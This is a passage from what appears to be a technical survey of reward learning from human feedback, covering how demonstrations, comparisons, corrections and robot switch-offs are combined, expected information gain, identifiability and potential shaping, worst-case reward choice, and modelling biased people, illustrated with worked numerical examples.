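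In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tried a less demanding method on real preferences between language-model answers. It assumes only that when one annotator makes two similar comparisons, the faster choice probably reflects the stronger preference. With simulated times, it needed 61 to 83% as much data as the standard model to reach the same performance. With the recorded times of 227 annotators, it didn't help. The annotators also had to rate and justify their choices, which may have hidden any link between speed and strength of preference. Agreement among the four people who judged each pair was a better guide to that strength, and using it raised the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by three percentage points.

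Xing recommends recording response times to distinguish options that are nearly equal from those with an important difference that is hard to see. In the experiment with tilted bars, average times fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good to 1.4 seconds when they differed most, but both bars were in plain view. Someone comparing two pieces of code who never notices a security hole in one will take about as long as if neither had one.

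## Combining kinds of feedback and deciding which to ask for

A robot's owner might demonstrate a route on Monday, push the robot aside on Tuesday and switch it off on Wednesday. Jeon and colleagues combine such signals by multiplying their likelihoods:

P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = Π [ exp(βᵢ · r(ψᵢ(cᵢ))) / Σ exp(βᵢ · r(ψᵢ(c))) ]

Here Π multiplies the terms for all n choices. Each choice has its own choice set, grounding function and β. The formula holds if the choices are independent given the reward function.

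Suppose the owner sends the robot round the rug (B) instead of over it (A). The next day, she presses the off switch when the robot is about to cross the rug. Stopping is worth 1 under r1 (protect the rug) and 0 under r2 (be quick). If β is 1 for both choices, her choice of route multiplies the odds on r1 by 3.3 and the press multiplies them by 6.1. Together they raise the probability of r1 from 50% to 95%. If people use the switch so erratically that its β is only 0.2, the press multiplies the odds by just 1.4, and the probability of r1 rises only to 82%.

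Jeon and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot arm that has to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. A hand-written reward worked in two training environments, but many other reward functions fitted it equally well and behaved differently in two test environments. An improved trajectory then ruled out those that gave up too much efficiency to stay near the table. After one more comparison, every remaining reward function produced the right behaviour in all four environments. The researchers chose the feedback themselves and assumed it was free of error, so the example shows what a good combination can do but not what people would typically provide.

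### One reward function or an average of several

A simpler approach is to learn a separate reward function from each kind of feedback and average them, but this can waste information. Suppose the demonstrations show how much someone minds mud and the comparisons show how much she minds delay. Each reward function then has one good estimate and one guess, and averaging mixes the estimates with the guesses. Multiplying the likelihoods avoids this, because feedback that carries no information about mud has the same likelihood whatever the mud weight is, so it doesn't change the estimate of that weight.

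*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* trains a reward model on each of six kinds of feedback and tests averaging the models in ten simulated environments, including walking robots and motorway driving. The six kinds are ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons between descriptions, where a description gives the reward of a group of similar situations. The paper repeats the process with five datasets of 10,000 items each. The average of all six models matched the best single kind in one running task but did no better than a typical single kind in a walking task. Preliminary tests suggested that using only some of the kinds works better than using all six.

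Descriptions and comparisons between them generally gave the best results, and descriptions also held up best when the researchers added noise. We probably can't infer much about people from this, because the program generated each description by averaging the true reward over a group of situations, and few people could supply such numbers.

The variational method of Baur and colleagues, described earlier, instead fits one reward function to four kinds of feedback. In their experiments, which also used simulated feedback, it did better than learning from any single kind, and the resulting policies were more robust to changes in the environment. The method needs no hand-set weights for each kind, but β and similar parameters still determine how much each answer counts.

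*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) treats all feedback as orderings of trajectories, which avoids the huge choice sets that demonstrations require.

### Measuring what a question is worth

If the learner can choose its questions, it needs a way to predict how useful an answer will be. The usual measure is *expected information gain*, the average amount by which the answer will reduce the learner's uncertainty about the reward. Uncertainty here means entropy, as defined earlier but with logarithms to base 2, so it is 1 bit for two equally likely candidates and 0 when one is certain. The gain from a question is

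entropy now − average entropy after the answer

and it also equals the average of

log₂ [ P(answer | r) / P(answer) ]

over reward functions drawn from the learner's current beliefs and the answers that people with those reward functions would give. The second form is convenient because the choice formula supplies P(answer | r) directly.

The table applies this to the rug example, with β at 1 and both candidates at 50%. The wide detour is again worth 4 under r1 and −1 under r2.

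| Question | P(first option) under r1 | P(first option) under r2 | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round the rug or stop? | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0 bits |
| Round the rug or over it? | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.30 bits |
| Detour or over the rug? | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.80 bits |

The learner would learn nothing from the first question because each answer is equally likely under both candidate reward functions. A good question has an answer that the learner can't predict now but could if it knew the reward function.

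The same calculation works across kinds of feedback. The learner computes the gain from the best comparison, the best starting point for a demonstration and so on, asks for the feedback with the highest gain, updates its beliefs and repeats. This method is *greedy* because the learner considers only the next answer.

### Demonstrations first, comparisons later

Jeon and colleagues tested active selection in eight 25 × 25 gridworlds, four for training and four for testing. The reward depended on the amounts of red, green and blue in each square. For each of 50 true reward functions, the learner made ten queries and could use demonstrations, comparisons or both.

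Demonstrations removed the most uncertainty at first but soon stopped helping, while comparisons reduced it more slowly but eventually by more. With both available, the learner asked for demonstrations early on and comparisons later. It reached lower regret than with demonstrations alone, and did so in fewer queries than with comparisons alone. Earlier researchers had chosen this order by hand, and the result seemed to justify that choice.

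Asking for demonstrations first and comparisons later makes sense when people don't make mistakes. One demonstration usually rules out more reward functions than one comparison. But once the same route is best under all the remaining reward functions, another demonstration of it adds nothing. The learner can still narrow them down by asking the person to compare two worse routes that those functions rank differently.

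The simulated people in this experiment were perfectly rational, and the learner discarded any reward function that contradicted an answer. It scored a comparison by the less helpful of its two possible answers but a demonstration by its average result, which biased the choice towards demonstrations.

Larian and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They prove that, with unlimited error-free answers, comparisons narrow down the reward more than demonstrations, corrections or stops do. But in a small gridworld, with 1 to 20 randomly chosen queries, demonstrations always left the fewest candidate reward functions, though comparisons had nearly caught up by 15 queries. Comparisons would probably catch up sooner if a learner chose them well, as in the 2020 experiment.

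The environments in which the learner gets feedback also matter. Larian and colleagues study *machine teaching*, in which a teacher who already knows the reward function picks the most useful environments and examples. They generated 50 gridworlds of 6 × 6 squares, kept 10 for testing, and repeated the experiment ten times. With the teacher's examples, the learner had zero regret in the test worlds for each of the four kinds of feedback. The same number of randomly chosen examples led to substantially higher regret for all four. The teacher needed about four environments for demonstrations and six for comparisons.

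A learner can't choose as well as this, because it doesn't know the answers in advance. The simulated teacher also made no mistakes, and Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback to future work.

### Why noisy people reverse the order

Ghosal and colleagues found that the best kind of feedback depends on how reliable people are. When demonstrations and comparisons had the same β, demonstrations carried the most information if β was high, but comparisons carried more if it was low. The result at low β is surprising because a demonstration is a choice from far more options than a comparison is.

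Their explanation is that many of those options reveal little about the reward, and a noisy person often picks one of them, while a comparison can leave such options out. In a simplified version of their example, a person has one of four equally likely aims, and there are 16 routes. Each aim makes a different route worth 1 point and all the others worth 0, so 12 routes are worth nothing under any aim. The learner can ask for a demonstration or for a comparison between two of the other four routes.

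| β | Gain from a demonstration | Gain from a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 bits | 0.02 bits |
| 1 | 0.05 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 2 | 0.31 bits | 0.24 bits |
| 5 | 1.69 bits | 0.47 bits |

At β = 0.5, the person demonstrates one of the 12 uninformative routes 72% of the time. At β = 5, she does so only 7% of the time, and her demonstration nearly always reveals her aim. The comparison provides at most half a bit, because half the time her aim involves neither of the routes on offer. In Ghosal and colleagues' more detailed example, demonstrations become more informative than comparisons once β rises above about 1.

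β will differ between kinds of feedback, and a learner with the wrong values may ask for the wrong kind. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with a β of 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops. They gave the learner either the correct values or a default of 1, separately for choosing questions and for interpreting answers. The values used for choosing questions mattered a great deal in these simulations, because the default gave all three kinds of feedback the same β even though comparisons were by far the most reliable.

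In another test, the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops, but the learner assumed 10 for all three. It still mostly asked for demonstrations, the most reliable kind, but trusted them too much. In this test, the values used to interpret answers had a larger effect than the values used to choose which feedback to ask for. A fixed rule such as "demonstrations first" would have worked for this second group of people but failed with the first.

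In the seven-person study described earlier, fitting β was especially helpful when the learner could choose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). But demonstrations were difficult by design, so a learner that discovered this was bound to benefit. Participants also gave all their demonstrations before their comparisons, so the learner apparently chose from recorded answers instead of questioning people live. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the best kind of feedback could also change during a session as people tire.

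None of these experiments accounted for the person's time. In the table above, a demonstration at β = 5 provides 3.6 times as much information as a comparison. If she could answer four comparisons in the time one demonstration takes, comparisons would therefore be the better use of her time, at least for the first few questions. Jeon and colleagues note that this time is easy to include in the calculation.

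*REALM* (Hagenow and Shah, 2025) accounts for the person's effort when a robot needs help during a task. The robot can offer a few options, ask for a correction or hand over control. It estimates how uncertain its next movements would remain after each kind of help, and penalises the kinds that demand more from the person. In a user study, people could complete tasks with little input. The method reduces the robot's uncertainty about what to do now, but doesn't infer a reward function.

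### Asking about what the teacher neglected

Expected information gain depends on the learner's current beliefs, which is a problem if earlier feedback has made it confident of something false. Suppose someone teaching a robot to carry coffee carefully keeps it away from her laptop but pays little attention to how close it gets to people. The learner may infer that she doesn't mind the robot coming close to people, and it then has to use its first questions to correct this mistake.

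Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, divide the features into three groups before the robot asks any questions. The robot keeps what it inferred from the demonstrations about the features the person attended to, discards what it inferred about those the person neglected, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so the usual calculation selects questions about them. The robot can also tell the person which feature to focus on.

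In two simulated robot-arm tasks, each starting from ten demonstrations, this method achieved 13.0% more reward than standard active learning after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in one configuration.

The improvement held in a study with twelve people, under favourable conditions. Each participant answered ten questions on each of two tasks, with and without the corrected beliefs and with and without explanations. Correcting the beliefs and adding explanations each significantly increased the reward (p < 0.001 for both), and combining them helped more. However, the researchers told the robot which features had been neglected and told participants what the task required. The study therefore tested the questions but not whether the robot could identify the neglected features itself. In the simulations, identifying the wrong features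 made the robot start from a worse position.

In simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but performance then declined. A person who attends only to the distance from people reveals nothing about how to weigh that against the distance from the laptop. Some participants also had difficulty with this trade-off, and one was unsure how much priority to give the highlighted feature.

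In an earlier study by the same researchers, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people gave new demonstrations on a real robot arm instead. Merker and colleagues compared the workload ratings from the two studies, each with 12 people. People rated answering questions as far less physically demanding than giving demonstrations (3.8 compared with 31.7). The difference in overall workload (17.4 compared with 24.2) was not statistically significant.

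### The kind of feedback as evidence

So far the learner has decided what kind of feedback it gets. If people can choose the kind themselves, their choice is also evidence about what they prefer, and multiplying the likelihoods leaves that evidence out. For example, someone who switches a robot off when she could have corrected it reveals that she preferred stopping it to any correction she could give. Jeon and colleagues call the choice of feedback type a *meta-choice*.

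They model it in two stages. The person first picks a kind of feedback, according to how good the robot's behaviour is likely to be if she uses it. She then picks an option of that kind by the usual formula. For kind i, the average reward she can expect is

Vᵢ(r) = Σ P(c | r, Cᵢ) · r(ψᵢ(c))

and the probabilities of the first stage and of the whole response are

P(kind i | r) = exp(β₀ · Vᵢ(r)) / Σ exp(β₀ · Vⱼ(r))

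P(kind i, option c* | r) = P(kind i | r) · P(c* | r, Cᵢ)

The new coefficient, β₀, measures how well she chooses between kinds of feedback. At β₀ = 0 she picks one at random, so her choice of kind carries no information.

Suppose a robot is about to cross three squares of lava to reach a goal worth 4 points. Its owner can switch it off, which is worth 0, or push it onto a path to the goal with only one square of lava. The learner assigns equal probability to each square costing her 2 points or 6. She switches the robot off. If the learner compares this only with doing nothing, the probability of the higher cost rises to just 53%, because switching off is better than carrying on at either cost. But if each square cost 2 points, the push would have been worth 2, and she would probably have used it. Taking the option to push into account raises the probability to 91% when β and β₀ are both 1.

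Jeon and colleagues simulated two gridworlds of this kind. In one, every possible correction led through lava, so switching off was best, and a learner that considered the meta-choice became more confident that lava was bad. In the other, a correction was best, and the person's decision not to switch the robot off showed that reaching the goal mattered to her. In both, this learner had lower regret in new environments than one that ignored the meta-choice, and the advantage grew with β₀.

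The inference is risky if people don't choose this way. The owner might press the switch because it is closer, because the robot is too heavy to push, or because she doesn't know that the robot responds to pushing. In the example, the learner would then assign 91% probability to a conclusion for which it had almost no evidence.

Jeon and colleagues tested this with 50 random reward functions and various assumed values of β₀. When the simulated person chose the kind of feedback at random, a learner that assumed her choice was not random had badly distorted beliefs and high regret. When she chose even moderately well, the exact value the learner assumed made little difference to its beliefs. Jeon and colleagues therefore advise ignoring the meta-choice if people are bad at it.

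All the people in these experiments were simulated, so the experiments don't show how well real people choose between a push and a switch. Designers could test this as Ghosal and colleagues fitted β, by giving people a known reward function and several ways to respond, then checking whether they use the response that best serves that function.

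## What choices leave undetermined even when the model is correct

Suppose the learner's choice model is exactly right and the learner can observe the same choice as often as it likes. It then knows how often the person picks each option. For two options A and B, dividing one choice probability by the other and taking the logarithm gives

log [P(A) / P(B)] = β · (r(A) − r(B))

A constant added to both rewards cancels out of the choice probability, and β and the rewards appear in it only as a product. So even with unlimited choices, we can't determine the constant, or distinguish someone who cares a lot but chooses carelessly from someone who cares less but chooses carefully.

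A reward function is *identifiable* if unlimited data from a correct choice model would single it out. Strictly speaking, choices alone never identify one, because they leave its scale and an added constant undetermined. A robot that only has to find the best option doesn't need the scale, because the same option wins at any scale. It would need the scale to weigh one person's wishes against another's. The constant is also harmless if it changes every option's total by the same amount. It is not harmless if the learner adds it to every move, because it then changes the totals of longer options more, as with the delivery van that never arrived.

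### Potential shaping

When the options are trajectories, the learner usually wants a reward for each step, and this leaves much more room for ambiguity. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way to change the reward of nearly every step without changing which behaviour is best. *Potential shaping* gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which must be 0 where the task ends. The new reward for moving from s to s′ is

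r′ = r + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a woman can walk straight from home to the station or stop at a café on the way. At the café, she can stay longer or leave for the station, where the walk ends. Let γ be 0.5, and let the potential be 10 at the café and 0 at home and at the station.

| Move | r | γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | r′ | Q-value under r | Q-value under r′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home to station | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
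| Home to café | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Stay in café | 2 | −5 | −3 | 6 | −4 |
| Café to station | 8 | −10 | −2 | 8 | −2 |

Under r, she mainly wants to arrive at the station with a coffee. Under r′, she loves arriving at the café and dislikes everything that comes after. But under both reward functions, the two Q-values at home differ by 1 and the two in the café differ by 2. With β = 1, both predict that she heads for the café 73% of the time and, once there, leaves for the station 88% of the time, so watching her every morning for years wouldn't show which one she has.

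Shaping adds the potential of each place when she arrives and subtracts it when she moves on. With discounting, the two amounts cancel, so the total for a complete walk changes only by the potential of her starting place.

### What each kind of data determines

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which changes to a reward function leave each kind of data unchanged. The table lists four kinds, from least to most informative, given unlimited data and a known β.

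| Data | What can still vary |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by someone who always acts optimally | Anything that keeps the same actions best wherever she goes |
| Demonstrations by a Boltzmann-rational person | Potential shaping, the split of an action's reward among its chance outcomes, and rewards in places she can't reach |
| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting point, and rewards in places she can't reach |
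| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of clips | Rewards for steps that can't happen |

If we raise the reward for reaching the station with a coffee from 8 to 800, an optimal person behaves as before, but a Boltzmann-rational person would almost never skip the café, so we can tell the two rewards apart from her demonstrations.

Choices don't reveal how reward depends on luck when a person must choose before knowing the outcome. Suppose a walker can take a shortcut with a level crossing that is open half the time. The shortcut might be worth 6 to her if the crossing is open and 0 if it is closed, or 3 either way. The average is 3 in both cases, and she has to decide before she knows whether the crossing is open, so she takes the shortcut equally often. Asking her to compare a walk in which the crossing was open with one in which it was closed would distinguish the two cases.

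Comparisons of complete walks still can't separate r from r′, because the direct walk is worth 4 and the walk via the café is worth 5 under both. Comparisons of clips can separate them, but only if she judges clips by total reward. Suppose one clip shows her walking from home to the café and another from home to the station. She would then prefer the café clip 5% of the time under r and 88% of the time under r′. If she judges clips by regret instead, the café clip has a regret of 0 and the station clip a regret of 1 under both functions, so her answers would be the same under both.

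Noisy comparisons of trajectories are more informative than perfect ones. Perfect comparisons reveal only the order of the trajectories, which may not determine the best policy, as with the earlier gamble whose prize could be 9 or 11. A Boltzmann-rational person's error rate also shows how far apart the trajectories' rewards are. Skalse and colleagues stress that this advantage depends on the exact form of the noise. A person who makes no mistakes can reveal the same information by choosing between gambles. For example, if she is indifferent between taking the café walk for certain and a gamble on two other walks, the odds of the gamble show where the café walk's reward lies between theirs. Her choices then leave open only the reward's scale, potential shaping with the same potential at every starting point, and rewards in places she can't reach.

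Combining two kinds of data always reduces the ambiguity if each settles something the other leaves open. But in a fixed environment, most kinds seem to leave similar things open, so adding another kind of feedback may speed up learning without changing what the learner can eventually know. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) applies the same approach to people with several objectives. It first describes which rewards produce the same answers, then examines what the learner can still guarantee.

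### When the ambiguity matters

If the robot will act in the environment where it learned, all four kinds of data in the table are enough to find an optimal policy. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner needs someone's true reward function to understand her preferences, but not just to imitate her. Ambiguity about the reward function also matters if circumstances change.

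Suppose the woman becomes less patient and her γ falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Under r, the café route is now worth 1 + 0.2 · 8 = 2.6, so she should go straight to the station for 4. Under r′, the café route is worth 6 − 0.2 · 2 = 5.6, so she should still go to the café. The potentials no longer cancel because the learner computed them with the old discount factor.

A change in the environment can have the same effect. Suppose the café closes for good, and anyone who sets off for it ends up walking on to the station. If the learner has stored one reward for each action, r gives 1 for setting off towards the café and r′ gives 6. A robot using r′ would send her to the closed café. Potential shaping alone wouldn't cause this mistake if the reward depended on where she ended up. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping preserves the best policies in every environment with the same γ. But the learner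 has never seen anyone set off for the café and reach the station directly, so it has no data on the reward for that outcome.

When rewards depend on the outcome, two reward functions can give an action the same average reward but different averages once the outcome probabilities change. For example, the shortcut's average of 3 also fits a reward of 600 when the crossing is open and −594 when it is closed. If the crossing is now open 51% of the time instead of 50%, the average rises to 14.9 under this reward function but only to 3.06 under the original one. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's outcome probabilities change at all, then for any average we choose, some reward function fits the old demonstrations perfectly and gives the action that average in the new environment.

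The proof relies on allowing rewards of enormous size. If every reward had to lie between −10 and 10, the shortcut's new average could only lie between 2.86 and 3.14. A sensible prior therefore limits the damage from small changes, but it does so by adding information that didn't come from the person's choices.

### Observing the same preferences in different situations

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, calculate exactly how much one policy leaves open. They assume that the person allows for noise in her own later choices, as in the 2010 model described earlier. Rearranging that model gives

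r(s, a) = log π(a | s) / β + V(s) − γ · E[V(next state)]

where π(a | s) is the probability that she takes action a in state s, V is the value of a state to her, and E averages over the states that might come next. Her behaviour determines the first term, but V can be any function at all. Each V gives a different reward function that produces the same behaviour.

With 10 states and 5 actions, for example, there are 50 rewards to find. The policy supplies only 40 independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state must add up to one. This leaves 10 unknowns, one for each state.

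The learner can recover the reward function up to a constant if it also has a second policy based on the same rewards but a different discount factor or a sufficiently different environment. For instance, the woman's behaviour at γ = 0.2 would help distinguish r from r′. With β = 1 and the simpler choice model from the café example, she would head for the café 20% of the time under r and 83% of the time under r′.

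Cao and colleagues demonstrated this with a randomly generated reward function for 10 states and 5 actions. They first gave their learner the exact policy for a discount factor of 0.95, and it found rewards that reproduced that policy almost perfectly but differed from the true rewards. When they added the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, the learner recovered the true rewards up to a constant from all six random starting points.

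Changing someone's surroundings is easier than changing her patience, but the two situations must not be too similar, or small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward. The method also assumes that her reward function is the same in both situations. If the learner instead combines data from two people, it must assume that they want the same things.

One environment can be enough if the task has a fixed deadline, because the learner then sees the same decisions made with different amounts of time left. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies this case in environments without chance events. The learner can recover each step's reward up to a constant if every situation can be reached from every other, the deadline is far enough away, and the lengths of all round trips share no common factor greater than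 one.

To see why round trips matter, suppose a mouse is in a maze where every move leads from a red room to a blue one or back. Without discounting, we could add a point for every red room and subtract one for every blue room. The totals for all paths with the same starting room and number of moves would change by the same amount, so the mouse's behaviour wouldn't reveal the difference. If the mouse can also stay where it is, it can spend more time in rooms of one colour, so the totals for paths of the same length can change by different amounts. Kim and colleagues therefore advise neuroscientists who want to infer what mice value to build mazes where a mouse can stay still.

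Observing behaviour for longer doesn't help if actions don't affect what happens next. In another example, the next state is random whatever the person does. Someone who loves one state then acts exactly like someone who is indifferent to all of them.

### Choosing among the rewards that remain

If no further data are available, the robot must act without knowing which of the remaining reward functions is right. Many methods simply pick one that fits. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the output whose worst possible loss is smallest:

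minimise over x: the maximum of Loss(r, x) over all r that fit the feedback

Here x is whatever the learner has to produce, such as a policy, and the loss measures how bad x would be if r were the true reward function.

Suppose r and r′ are the only candidates left when the café closes. Going straight to the station loses nothing under r but 2 points under r′. Setting off for the café loses 3 points under r and nothing under r′. The straight route therefore has the smaller worst-case loss. A robot that may choose at random can reduce the worst-case average loss to 1.2 points by taking the straight route 60% of the time, which gives the same average loss under either candidate.

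This approach needs a limit on the size of the rewards. Without one, potential shaping could make the worst case as bad as we like, and every policy would look equally bad. Lazzati and Metelli restrict the reward for each step to between 0 and 1.

The Rob-ReL algorithm applies the idea to estimating how strongly someone prefers one policy to another, which is a narrower problem than planning. It finds the largest and smallest differences in total reward that fit the feedback and returns the midpoint, so the worst-case error is half the distance between those two values. Given enough data, this error provably exceeds the best achievable worst case by at most a chosen margin, with high probability. The data and computation required grow only polynomially as the task gets larger or the margin smaller. The proof assumes that at least one reward function satisfies all the feedback with room to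 spare.

In an experiment with the algorithm Rob-ReL, a simulated person named Alice valued three kinds of object on a three-lane road. Rob-ReL had to estimate how much she preferred always steering right to always steering left. The true difference was 0.39. After one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories, any difference from −0.62 to 1.02 was still possible. Rob-ReL returned 0.2, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.82. A learner that picked an arbitrary reward function that fit this feedback could have been wrong by up to 1.64.

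Since the range includes zero, the feedback hadn't even settled which policy Alice preferred. This is useful to know before a robot acts on the estimate, and a learner that returned a single reward function would not have shown it. The guarantee depends on error-free feedback, because the algorithm treats comparisons as strict constraints and one wrong answer could eliminate the true reward function.

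Planning for the worst case can also be too cautious and is often hard to compute. In the follow-up paper *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) therefore plan with the average of the remaining reward functions. This average depends on how much weight each function gets. Even treating every reward between −1 and 1 as equally likely makes some policies more likely than others to be optimal, so they choose weights that make all policies equally likely in the environment where the person gave the demonstrations.

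For an optimal person, the average then assigns 1 to the action she took in each state she visited and 0 to every other action in that state. In simulated grids where the controls had been reversed, the resulting policy mostly tried to repeat the original actions. The same rule would send the woman towards the closed café because she went there when it was open. With no information about why she acted as she did, repeating her actions may be a reasonable default, but it loses much of the advantage that a reward function was supposed to have over imitation.

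### What limited data leave untested

With limited data, a learner can infer less than these results suggest, especially about strong preferences. If β is 1 and a person picks the better of two options 300 times out of 300, the learner can infer that the reward gap is large, but not whether it is 6 points or 60. The result for clips also requires many repetitions of every possible kind of comparison, including comparisons of single steps.

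Options that are never offered are a bigger problem. Suppose a learner scores 999 of 1,000 routes correctly but gives the remaining one, which was never offered, 10 points too many. The average error is only 0.01 points per route, but a robot that picks the highest-scoring route may take the overrated one every time.

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) show mathematically that a low enough average error guarantees low regret, but that a learned reward function can have a small error on its data and still lead to a policy with high regret. This happens mainly because training a policy changes its behaviour, so the policy can end up in situations that were rare in the data. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues studied a related failure, where a learned reward function stops working when developers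 reuse it to train a new policy from scratch. The new policy may try things that the original one never did. Collecting new comparisons during training, as Christiano and colleagues did, helps because the comparisons cover the behaviour that the current policy has discovered.

A Bayesian learner can at least keep track of which rewards the choices haven't tested. Its probabilities for an untested reward stay at the prior, unless the prior links that reward to something the choices did test. If the designer never thought about lava, for example, the learner can ask about it before the robot reaches any.

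## Systematic human bias and the limits of learning the choice model

Random mistakes tend to average out over many choices, but biases don't. Someone who never plans more than a few minutes ahead passes up the same distant reward every day, and a learner that assumes her mistakes are independent will assign an ever higher probability to her not wanting it. Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β partly corrects for this problem with short-sighted people but doesn't help with optimistic ones. A designer could instead model the bias itself, which raises the questions of how accurate the model has to be and whether the learner could infer the bias from data.

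### Biases as changes to the Bellman update

The *Bellman update* is the standard calculation for finding the best behaviour in a task. It starts from a guess at the value V of every state and repeatedly replaces each guess with a better one:

V(s) ← max Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)]

For each action a, the sum averages over the possible next states s′ the immediate reward plus the discounted value of s′. Each state's new value is the largest of these averages. After enough rounds the values stop changing, and these are the optimal values, which a rational person would act on.

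*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) models a bias as a change to one part of this formula, so the person still plans but uses the wrong numbers.

| Bias | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Myopia | γ is smaller, or planning stops after a few rounds | With γ at 0.5 instead of 0.99, a reward ten steps away counts for 0.1% of its size instead of 90% |
| Optimism | Each outcome's probability is multiplied by exp(ω · its value), then rescaled | With ω = 1, she treats an even chance of 2 or 0 as an 88% chance of 2 |
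| Illusion of control | Each probability is raised to the power n, then rescaled | With n = 2, she expects a move that works 80% of the time to work 94% of the time |
| Loss aversion | A gain of r counts as log(1 + r), and a loss of the same size as −c · log(1 + r) | With c = 2, a gain of 10 counts as 2.4 and a loss of 10 as −4.8 |

They also modelled Boltzmann-rational people, people who discount the near future steeply and the far future gently, and the "extremal" people described earlier, who care mainly about the most intense moment.

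All the people were simulated. Researchers can't choose a real volunteer's biases or independently check what she wants. The main experiment used 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with 10 states and two actions. Three of the states each carried a reward with four possible values, which gives 64 candidate reward functions. The learner observed 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and calculated the exact posterior, so approximation errors did not affect the results.

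### Mistaking a bias for noise

Chan and colleagues scored the learner by its *log loss*, the average of −log(probability given to the true reward function). Lower is better, and a learner that gives all 64 candidates the same probability scores 4.16. When the simulated person was biased but the learner assumed she was Boltzmann-rational with a β of 10, the learner could score worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its prior.

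A small example shows how evidence can do this much harm. A woman can go to a snack bar round the corner, which is worth 1 to her, or to a restaurant across town, which is worth either 4 or 0. The learner considers both values equally likely. She plans too few steps ahead to consider the restaurant, so she goes to the snack bar whatever the restaurant is worth. A learner that assumes she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 calculates that she would do this 73% of the time if the restaurant were worth 0, but only 5% of the time if it were worth 4. After one visit, its probability for 4 drops from 50% to 6%, which is a slight improvement if the restaurant is worth 0 but badly wrong if it is worth 4. Averaged over the two cases, its log loss is 1.43, compared with 0.69 if it had kept its prior. A learner that knew about her short horizon would correctly have learned nothing from the visit.

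A rough model of the bias often helps. In many cases the learner did better with the right type of bias at the wrong strength than with the Boltzmann model. It also did better than with the Boltzmann model even when it confused the two kinds of myopia in the table, assuming a small γ when the person stopped planning after a few steps, or the reverse. However, each simulated person had only one bias, and real people have several at once.

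### How a bias can reveal more than rationality

With 30 steps of behaviour, a learner with the correct model could infer the reward better from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. This was true for at least one strength of every bias except loss aversion. Optimism with ω at 3.16 worked best.

The claim is limited because Chan and colleagues picked the best strength of each bias after seeing the results, and many other strengths made inference harder. The label "illusion of control" is also misleading here. At its best setting, n = 0.1, a person underestimates her control, expecting a move that works 80% of the time to work only 53% of the time.

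Their driving example shows where the additional information comes from. A driver wants to merge into the right-hand lane, where two slower cars are travelling, while maintaining her speed. The learner considers four possible weights on speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars under all four weights, so her behaviour reveals almost nothing about which one she has. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead also merges if speed matters little to her, but if it matters enough, she leaves the road to overtake the car in front, which shows the learner that she cares about speed.

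| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Log loss if behaviour splits the four weights |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.383 | 1.386 (no split) |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.824 (three and one) |
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.693 (two and two) |

The right-hand column shows the score of a learner that could tell only which group the driver's weight was in. The match suggests that even the most revealing driver let the learner narrow four candidates only to two.

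Rational people with different aims often make the same choices, but a bias can make their choices differ and so help reveal their aims. Noise can also help, because a person's error rate shows how far apart the options' rewards are. Chan and colleagues prove that noisy behaviour can be arbitrarily more informative than perfect behaviour.

To benefit from the bias, the learner needs a model precise enough to specify that the driver plans three steps ahead and not seven. More accurate weights also didn't always lead to better driving. With a method that returns a single estimate, the weights were most accurate for the three-step driver, but a car using the estimate from the five-step driver earned a higher reward. The researchers suggest training people to act myopically when they demonstrate a task, though this is more practical in a simulator than on a road.

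### How far a small error can mislead the learner

Since no model of people will ever be perfect, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward. They measure the model's error by its *divergence* from the person, which is the average, over the choices she really makes, of

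log(real probability / assumed probability)

The divergence between a person's choice probabilities and the model's is zero only if the two sets of probabilities agree. If the person picks one of two options 80% of the time and the model predicts 74%, the divergence is about 0.01.

They begin with bad news for tasks with continuous actions. For any assumed model, any data and any limit on the divergence, however small, they construct a person who stays within the limit but whose true reward weights are far from the inferred ones. The distance can be half of the largest distance between any two candidates. (The theorem promises half of the largest *squared* distance, which is too strong. If a weight lies between 0 and 1 and the learner infers 0.5, the squared error can't exceed a quarter.)

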